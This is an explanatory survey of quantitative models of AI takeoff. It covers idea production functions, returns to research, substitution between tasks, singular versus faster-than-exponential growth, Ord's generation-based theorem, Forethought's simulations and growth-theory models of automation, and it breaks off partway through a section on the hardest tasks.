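# Quantitative economic and compute models of AI takeoff

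## What a takeoff model contains

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a noticeable share of the world's mental work to doing nearly all of it. A takeoff model is a set of equations, or a computer simulation built on them, that estimates how long that period would last and how quickly AI would improve and the economy would grow during it. Nearly all such models depend on feedback, in which AI does some of the research that leads to better AI and earns some of the money that pays for that research. Each improvement brings the next one sooner if the feedback is strong, but otherwise progress continues at roughly its old pace or fades.

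People build these models mainly because society needs time to react. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that a fast takeoff would bring fewer early warnings, leave less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and give a single developer a better chance of getting far ahead of everyone else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI progress could outrun normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare beforehand. Another reason is that building a model makes forecasters write down their many half-formed views about AI where others can change them. AI Futures Project gives this as a motive for its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and concedes that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive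 guesses.

### Capability and output

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how fast AI improves, from impact takeoff, how fast AI changes the world. Either can be faster than the other. Regulators might keep very capable systems out of most industries for decades, in which case capabilities would improve quickly while output grew slowly. Or companies might adopt later systems much faster than earlier ones, so that the economic effects arrive over a shorter period than the technical advances behind them.

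The usual measure of impact is gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Capability is harder to measure. Davidson uses the automated task share, here the fraction of cognitive tasks in the economy that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes to their workflows within a year and would profit from doing so. The share also depends on how many copies of the AI the world's chips can run. If people write a billion emails a day, an AI that writes excellent emails has automated the task only once there are enough copies to write more than a billion a day. Davidson measures takeoff as the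 time it takes to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, and he admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary.

A model of capability needs extra equations before it can forecast output, because output also depends on physical inputs. Building a house takes land and timber as well as thought, and more thought does not replace them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to grow for AI research to accelerate, so an AI company's research could in principle speed up greatly with little effect on the wider economy.

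### Once round the loop

An AI developer's chip budget and the price of hardware determine how much computation it gets, which forecasters call physical compute. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an online forecasting tool, calculates physical compute this way. The developer's researchers supply the algorithms. Compute and algorithms determine how capable the trained system is, and a more capable system can take over more tasks.

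Automation then feeds back into AI progress by several routes, which Davidson sketched in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. Automating tasks in AI research makes algorithms improve faster, and automating tasks in chip development makes compute cheaper. Automation in the wider economy creates value and attracts investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the route through algorithms the "core feedback loop" and the routes through income "economic feedback loops". The same equations can describe the income of a whole country or of a single AI firm whose revenue pays for its next data centre.

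The routes differ greatly in speed. A company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, but new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out. Much of the literature is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. The larger models cover more of the loop. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates software, hardware and spending together, while *GATE* (2025) links AI investment to automation and economic growth. The models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, focus on the automation of software research at a leading company.

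Any step that doesn't speed up can become a bottleneck. Researchers may run short of compute for experiments or of data to train on. A few tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as a three-month training run, take time. Most disputes over whether takeoff will be fast or slow are about how much one of these constraints would limit progress.

### Effective compute

Better chips and better algorithms both make AI more capable, so modellers combine them into a single quantity called effective compute. It is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company buys ten times as many chips, and its researchers find algorithms that reach any given level of performance with a third of the computation. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and effective compute has risen by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30. With the old algorithms, the company would have needed thirty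 times as many chips to get the same result.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. Modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. In this example, the chips contribute 1 OOM and the algorithms about 0.5.

Treating an algorithmic advance as a reduction in the computation needed implies that enough chips could always have replaced it. Davidson's framework explicitly assumes that some quantity of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have sufficed to build human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Such a model cannot represent an insight that no amount of computation could replace. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic gains are larger in the biggest training runs than in small ones. If so, a figure such as "three times as efficient" holds only at a stated scale.

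### From research effort to progress

At the centre of most takeoff models stands an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the existing level of technology. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The model's behavior depends mainly on the two exponents.

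Lambda (λ) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. Beta (β) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. At β = 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same team can sustain.

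To keep progress steady, R^λ must rise by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles, so research effort R must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is therefore the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 0.5, effort must quadruple for every doubling of A. Economists can count cumulative effort instead, because it grows at the same rate as current effort when effort grows exponentially. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of estimating r from data.

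Full automation gives r a second meaning. Once AI does all the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. In the simplest version R equals C × A, where C is a fixed amount of compute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution, which turns the equation into

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

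Each doubling of A now doubles the research workforce as well. The larger workforce multiplies progress by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, which is the same as r exceeding one. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth holds steady; below one, it slows. (Ord himself uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His r and λ/β differ in value but pass one at the same point.)

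As an illustration, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes about 87% as long as the one before. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes about 93% as long. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. The value of r also changes over time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, includes a ceiling on software efficiency, and returns worsen as progress nears it.

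The weakest part of this construction is that it treats AI researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A combines the two. If a model includes only efficiency, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, which is hard to believe. Ord similarly objects that such equations describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, though he thinks they may still serve as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

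### When one task holds up another

Before full automation, AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. The pace of research then depends on how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), which is the percentage by which a firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

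Take a laboratory whose research consists of two equally weighted tasks, writing code and running experiments. AI multiplies the output of code and leaves experiments as they were. The standard formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, gives these increases in total research output:

| σ | Code × 10 | Code × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
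| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |

Unlimited code can at most double the total when σ is 0.5, but there is no ceiling when σ is one or above. Cunningham and colleagues give an example that works out to a σ of 0.5, in which an AI system needs two processes and its total compute is the sum of what each uses. Improving only one process produces a burst of growth that fades as the other comes to use nearly all the compute.

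The same arithmetic explains why two popular measures of AI's usefulness give different numbers. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The AI research progress multiplier is the same ratio for AI research as a whole. In the laboratory above, at σ = 0.5, a coding uplift of ten corresponds to a progress multiplier of 1.8.

### Exponential, faster and singular growth

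A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals. Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. It is singular when doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

The last two are easy to confuse because doubling times shrink towards zero in both. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so the growth is singular. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5), and continue in that pattern, their sum grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that the usual equation, in which dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, cannot produce this middle case, because growth is singular if the power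 is even slightly above one. A modeller who picks that equation therefore rules out growth that is faster than exponential but not singular before looking at any data.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capabilities will actually become infinite, and treats a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that date because something it omits starts to dominate. The term "intelligence explosion" is used in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which doesn't require a singularity.

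### Time horizons and milestones

Modellers need a measure of capability to connect their equations with actual AI systems. A common choice is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI takes.

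The unit is intuitive, but equal proportional gains are not equally difficult. Fithian re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) share this worry, warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

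Models also need finishing lines. The AI Futures Project defines several, and three of them matter most:

- An Automated Coder is a coding AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With the AI and no human coders, the company's work would go as fast as with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the company's compute.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. It is the project's stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. The working test is whether the AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
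- Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project asks that its lead over the best human be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

The Automated Coder is by far the narrowest of the three. A company could reach it and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

### What the evidence can show

Theory can prove conditional claims, such as that growth explodes if r exceeds one and nothing else gets in the way, but it can't determine whether r exceeds one. Simulations combine many conditions and show which assumptions most affect the result, but if the inputs are guesses, the predicted dates are guesses too.

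Historical data can supply the missing parameters if researchers can decide what to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that the research input for progress in chess programs might be the few people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count can grow far faster, which lowers the estimated returns. Measurements inside AI companies capture the feedback most directly, because AI does AI research there, but outsiders seldom see them. Anthropic gave METR access to its records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

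Several models are now old enough that their forecasts can also be checked against events. A good record so far counts in a model's favor, but it covers years when people still did much of the research, and the most dramatic predictions concern the years after they stop. Macroeconomic data, such as output and investment, can show whether an acceleration has reached the wider economy, but probably only late. Davidson warns that the economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

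## Equations of self-improving AI, from Good to Ord

The argument that AI could speed up its own development predates any model of it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good put no numbers in the argument, and without them his conclusion doesn't follow. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first. Later writers used equations to study how large the successive improvements would be and how quickly they would come.

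### Solomonoff's infinity point

The argument became a pair of equations in Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the efforts of computer scientists kept it falling. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If people spend money on artificial computer scientists at a rate s, then

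dc/dt = s × x

dx/dt = 0.173 × c × x

In the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same budget add more artificial scientists. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant 0.173 is ln 2 / 4, which makes x double every four years as long as the community stays at its original size. The second equation is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, so extra researchers never duplicate one another's work and ideas never get harder to find.

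On those generous terms, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive s. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years for s = 1, a budget that at starting prices would buy the equal of the whole human community every year. He got 11.11 years for s = 0.1 and 21.51 for s = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays infinity by only 17 years. Exact solutions come out about a tenth of a year earlier. He guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1, which put his "infinity point" about eleven years later still. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he didn't take this one literally, but he did expect a growth factor of at least 100.

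Ord gives a simpler version that leaves out money. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of improving computer chips and run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

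Chip designers have in fact needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. But when Solomonoff reconsidered his model in an afterword, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail while human scientists have to talk. That would put λ above one, though later modellers have generally kept it at one or below.

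### Slower routes to infinity, and a way of missing it

Self-improving machines can reach infinite speed in finite time only if their speed grows fast enough from one generation to the next. In the simplest case, each generation designs the next, and takes less time in proportion to its speed. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of the original time. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so the machines never reach infinite speed. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the durations are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 …, which add up to about 1.64, so the machines reach infinite speed in less than twice the time the first generation took. The roboticist Hans Moravec found both results in work that Ord dates to 1999 and 2003. He also found the border between them, at a speed-up slightly above n × log n × log log n and so on. The exponential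 improvement that Solomonoff assumed is therefore far more than a singularity requires.

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical one unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. It would hold if there were A researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to log A. The solution is a double exponential, in which A squares at regular intervals, for example from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

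### Yudkowsky's missing number

Models of faster growth already existed in 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that hardly anyone had formally modelled minds building smarter minds. He called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

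He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above it. Yudkowsky described three positions on AI in these terms:

- With k below one there is a fizzle. Suppose the return on work w is only log w. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908, and if it reinvests those as well, its return rises to just 6.915.
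- With k slightly above one, AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the world economy doubles every month to every year, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted.
- With k far above one there is an explosion. Evolution didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain in human ability, and people have never been able to spend the proceeds of their discoveries on bigger or faster brains. An AI could.

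The reactor also shows that k alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times as fast, entirely because each generation of neutrons would have been shorter.

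Yudkowsky didn't estimate k for AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands the range of possible thinking machines that well. So Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve of returns precisely enough for historical evidence to refute it, and he left the rest as an open problem.

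### Software alone

Recent modellers have largely measured efficiency instead of intelligence. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the idea production function implies that the growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds one.

Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. A must increase about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a month, A rises roughly ten-million-fold in the first year, compared with 4,096-fold if every doubling took a month. In the equation, A reaches infinity after about 15 months. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires A to rise by 10 OOMs, so it can happen only if software has that much room to improve.

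Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this condition to AI companies in a 2025 paper for Forethought. They asked whether r would exceed one after AI had taken over all the research. Relying mainly on past gains in software efficiency, and allowing for limited compute for experiments, they thought a reasonable range for r was 0.5 to 2, which includes values above and below one. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that the software loop alone would produce acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human delays. They add that growth can accelerate for a long time, as when humanity took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million people and only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. But they note that in any such process, r eventually falls below one as the system nears some limit.

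### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Tom Houlden built that limit into their simulation for Forethought. It begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the company's compute stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation:

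| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on AI labour, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median λ is only 0.3 because it is the product of 0.6, which adjusts for duplicated work, and 0.5, which is labour's share of research inputs. Compute for experiments makes up the other half. Multiplying by this share assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, so scarce experiments slow research but never cap it.

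The AI workforce does 900 times as much thinking as the people it replaces, but the model's formula gives only a 15-fold initial speed-up in software progress. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a larger factor, 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10- to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

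They acknowledge that the ceiling is largely guesswork. They suppose that training the first such AI takes 10^28 computational operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning. That leaves 4 OOMs to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 6. They add another 4 to 10 because human learning is itself inefficient. A brain has far more connections than experiences to train them on, and even an expert spends much of the day on other things. In the simulation, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at its median of 1.2, it falls below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so progress accelerates for about 2 of the 11 OOMs and then slows.

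Davidson and Houlden report these probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They trust these figures to one digit at most. The years measure overall AI progress, which they attribute half to software and half to compute, so three years' progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it has recently. About 60% of the random draws for the initial speed-up are above six. Ten years' progress in one year requires a factor of twenty, and about 17% of the draws are above that. The one-year results are therefore almost what the model would give if the pace of progress jumped once and then held steady. Runs that speed up roughly offset runs that slow down.

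The feedback matters more over four months. Making three years' progress in that time requires an eighteenfold speed-up. About 21% of draws start with a speed-up that large, but 41% of runs make three years' progress in four months. In another variant, AI takes over the research gradually. This variant starts further from the ceiling and with a higher r, and it gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year.

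### Improvement in generations

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, so the improved AI starts work on the next improvement the moment A rises. In August 2026 Ord objected that real improvement comes in generations. Someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute, and until then the old one does the research.

If each generation adds A² to A, then A grows from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806. Each gain is finite, and if all generations take the same time, only finitely many finish before any given date, so A stays finite. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time counted in generations, A starts at 2 and reaches infinity after half a generation, before the first successor exists.

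A singularity is still possible if the generations get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ … be the durations of successive generations. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The durations add up to a finite total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradox about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
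- The gains in A add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every finite level.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, only finitely many generations finish by any date, and without the second, A stays below some bound even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, A passes every level within a finite time.

Ord gives one example without a singularity and one with. In the first, the nth generation takes, say, 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. But the durations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity because the durations have a finite total while the gains still add up to infinity.

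In these examples, the distinction matters little in practice. The process without a singularity produces its 620-digit number in just over two years, while the singular one adds about 5 to A in its first five years and takes about a century to reach infinity. Ord says that growth short of a singularity may be dangerous enough, since even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

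### Why growth without a singularity becomes the default

In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular requires a special form, such as Kurzweil's A × log A. It arises more easily in models with discrete generations. If generations can't get shorter than some minimum, no singularity is possible however large the gains become, but growth is still faster than exponential if the gains grow faster than A.

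Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

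Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 10% less time than the last. If the generations kept shortening this way, A would reach infinity after 120 months. If no generation can take less than one month, growth is the same for the first 110 months, but after that A doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects roughly this sequence: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens the generations, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling-off as AI nears some limit.

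Nobody watching the first nine years of this example could tell which version they were in. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity at a finite date. Doubling times don't show whether growth will do so either, because they can shrink towards zero when each generation brings larger gains, even if every generation takes a year. Ord concludes that an r above one is limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

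### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Eth and Davidson had already considered the most obvious delay: a new model must train for about three months before it can do research. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published more than a year before Ord's paper, Davidson argues that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train models faster. An algorithm that needs half the computation can train an equally capable model in half the time, if the work divides well among many chips.

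By his rough median estimate, software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training must also become twice as fast to keep up, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater where acceleration would have been extreme. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, it now takes two.

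That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs steadily as progress speeds up. Davidson also made a spreadsheet model in which training runs still last 100 days when AI takes over the research. In one case, software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. Only very extreme inputs bring the time with retraining below ten months. If training takes 30 days at the start, retraining roughly doubles the time to infinity instead of tripling it.

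Davidson's reply and Ord's theorem are compatible. If training time kept halving forever at regular steps, the durations would have a finite total and the Zeno condition would hold. Davidson doesn't suggest that this could happen, and a ceiling on software would prevent it. At six doublings of software for each halving, 36 doublings, or about 11 OOMs, would cut a 90-day run to about a day and a half. Whether training can get that short matters much more for the speed of takeoff than whether the equations reach infinity. In 2026 Eth and Davidson joined Chan and colleagues in saying that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Companies might keep improving an existing model after its main training run, or reach a given level of ability with less training, but it is unclear how far either approach can go.

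## Growth theory: when automation makes growth explosive

Models of self-improving AI describe a feedback loop within a single research effort. Economists study a second loop that runs through the whole economy, in which machines produce goods and people invest part of the proceeds in more machines. This loop has run since the Industrial Revolution without making growth explosive, because machines have needed people to work with them and investment doesn't produce more people. Growth theorists have calculated what share of tasks machines would have to take over to remove this limit. Their answers range from 13% to all of them, mostly because they disagree about how easily more output from one task can make up for too little from another.

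### Machines take over tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described production as a list of tasks. People do all of them at first. When someone invents a machine for a task, a unit of capital replaces a unit of labour there, and the workers move to the tasks that remain. Zeira combined the tasks by multiplication, which sets the elasticity of substitution σ at one. If machines do a share f of the tasks, weighted by their importance in production, total output is

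Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

K is the stock of capital, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. Suppose people always invest the same share of output. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−f), where g is the growth rate of A and f is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If g is 1%, output per worker grows 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 10% when they do nine tenths.

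History doesn't fit this. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet American growth and the share of income going to capital owners held roughly steady for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested in 2016 that one reason may be that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep f constant. AI could end that balance. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that new tasks draw on the same finite set of human abilities as old ones, so machines with all those abilities could do the new tasks too.

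### The ceiling set by human work

Aghion and his co-authors explain the steadiness differently. They set σ below one, so output depends most on whatever is scarcest. William Baumol had noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheaper, while spending shifts towards services whose productivity hardly improves. Automation works the same way in the model. As machines produce more in the automated tasks, the price of that output falls, and most income can keep going to the people who do the remaining tasks.

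If σ is 0.5 and a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour, output becomes

Y = A / [f²/K + (1−f)²/L]

If machines become so plentiful that the term with K vanishes, output is A × L / (1−f)², compared with A × L when people do everything. Automating half the tasks can therefore raise output at most 4 times, and automating 90% at most 100 times. In the half-automated case, output doubles once because the automated tasks have unlimited output, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with unlimited code. It doubles again because the workers who leave those tasks double the labour available for each remaining task.

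For other values of σ below one, the ceiling is (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)):

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 320 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Even a low ceiling leaves room for a great deal of growth, but approaching it requires capital. With ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises output 11-fold, compared with a ceiling of 100-fold.

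Because the ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks, continual automation can produce steady growth. Suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling then rises by 2% a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. Aghion and colleagues simulated a case with that growth rate. The automated share of tasks approached 100%, yet capital's share of income levelled off at about a third, because the few tasks left to people were essential and expensive. This result requires investment to keep up with automation, and automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If the machines also improve, then growth, capital's share or both will usually rise.

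### Ways for growth to explode

Human work can hold back research in the same way. If AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and σ is below one, human researchers remain the scarce input. Technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently faster but still only exponential.

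When machines do all the production, however, output is A × K, and the capital stock grows at a rate of s × A − δ, where s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. For example, if a machine produces half its own value in a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out, capital grows by 7.5% a year. If machines become twice as productive, it grows by 20% a year. Growth therefore accelerates as long as technology improves, but if A grows exponentially, output never reaches infinity.

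Output can become infinite in finite time when machines do all the research, even if people still produce all the goods. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve the technology. When λ = 1, this feedback produces a singularity if β < 1. This is the same condition as r > 1, but here the extra research effort comes from buying more machines rather than running better software on the same chips.

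If σ is exactly one, partial automation is enough. Let f_Y be the automated share of production tasks and f_A the automated share of research tasks. Growth is singular if

f_A / [β × (1 − f_Y)] > 1

If β is 0.5, automating half of each is more than enough, since the left side equals 2. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3.1 for the whole American economy. At that value, both shares would have to exceed 76%.

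Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own explosive-growth results. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find suggests a high β, and an AI that searches better than people do would still be searching the same pool of ideas. Some tasks may also be hard to improve with any amount of intelligence. Computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. When σ is below one, growth depends more on the slowly improving power plants than on the computers, and economic growth has not sped up along with computing. Incentives to innovate could also fail. If each invention displaces the last one almost immediately, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human work needed for the next.

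### How hard the last tasks are

With σ below one, an explosion depends on machines reaching the final tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Walking over uneven ground, which people find effortless, takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers. In their model, the limit of what machines can do moves up this ranking at an exponential rate, in line with past trends in computing.

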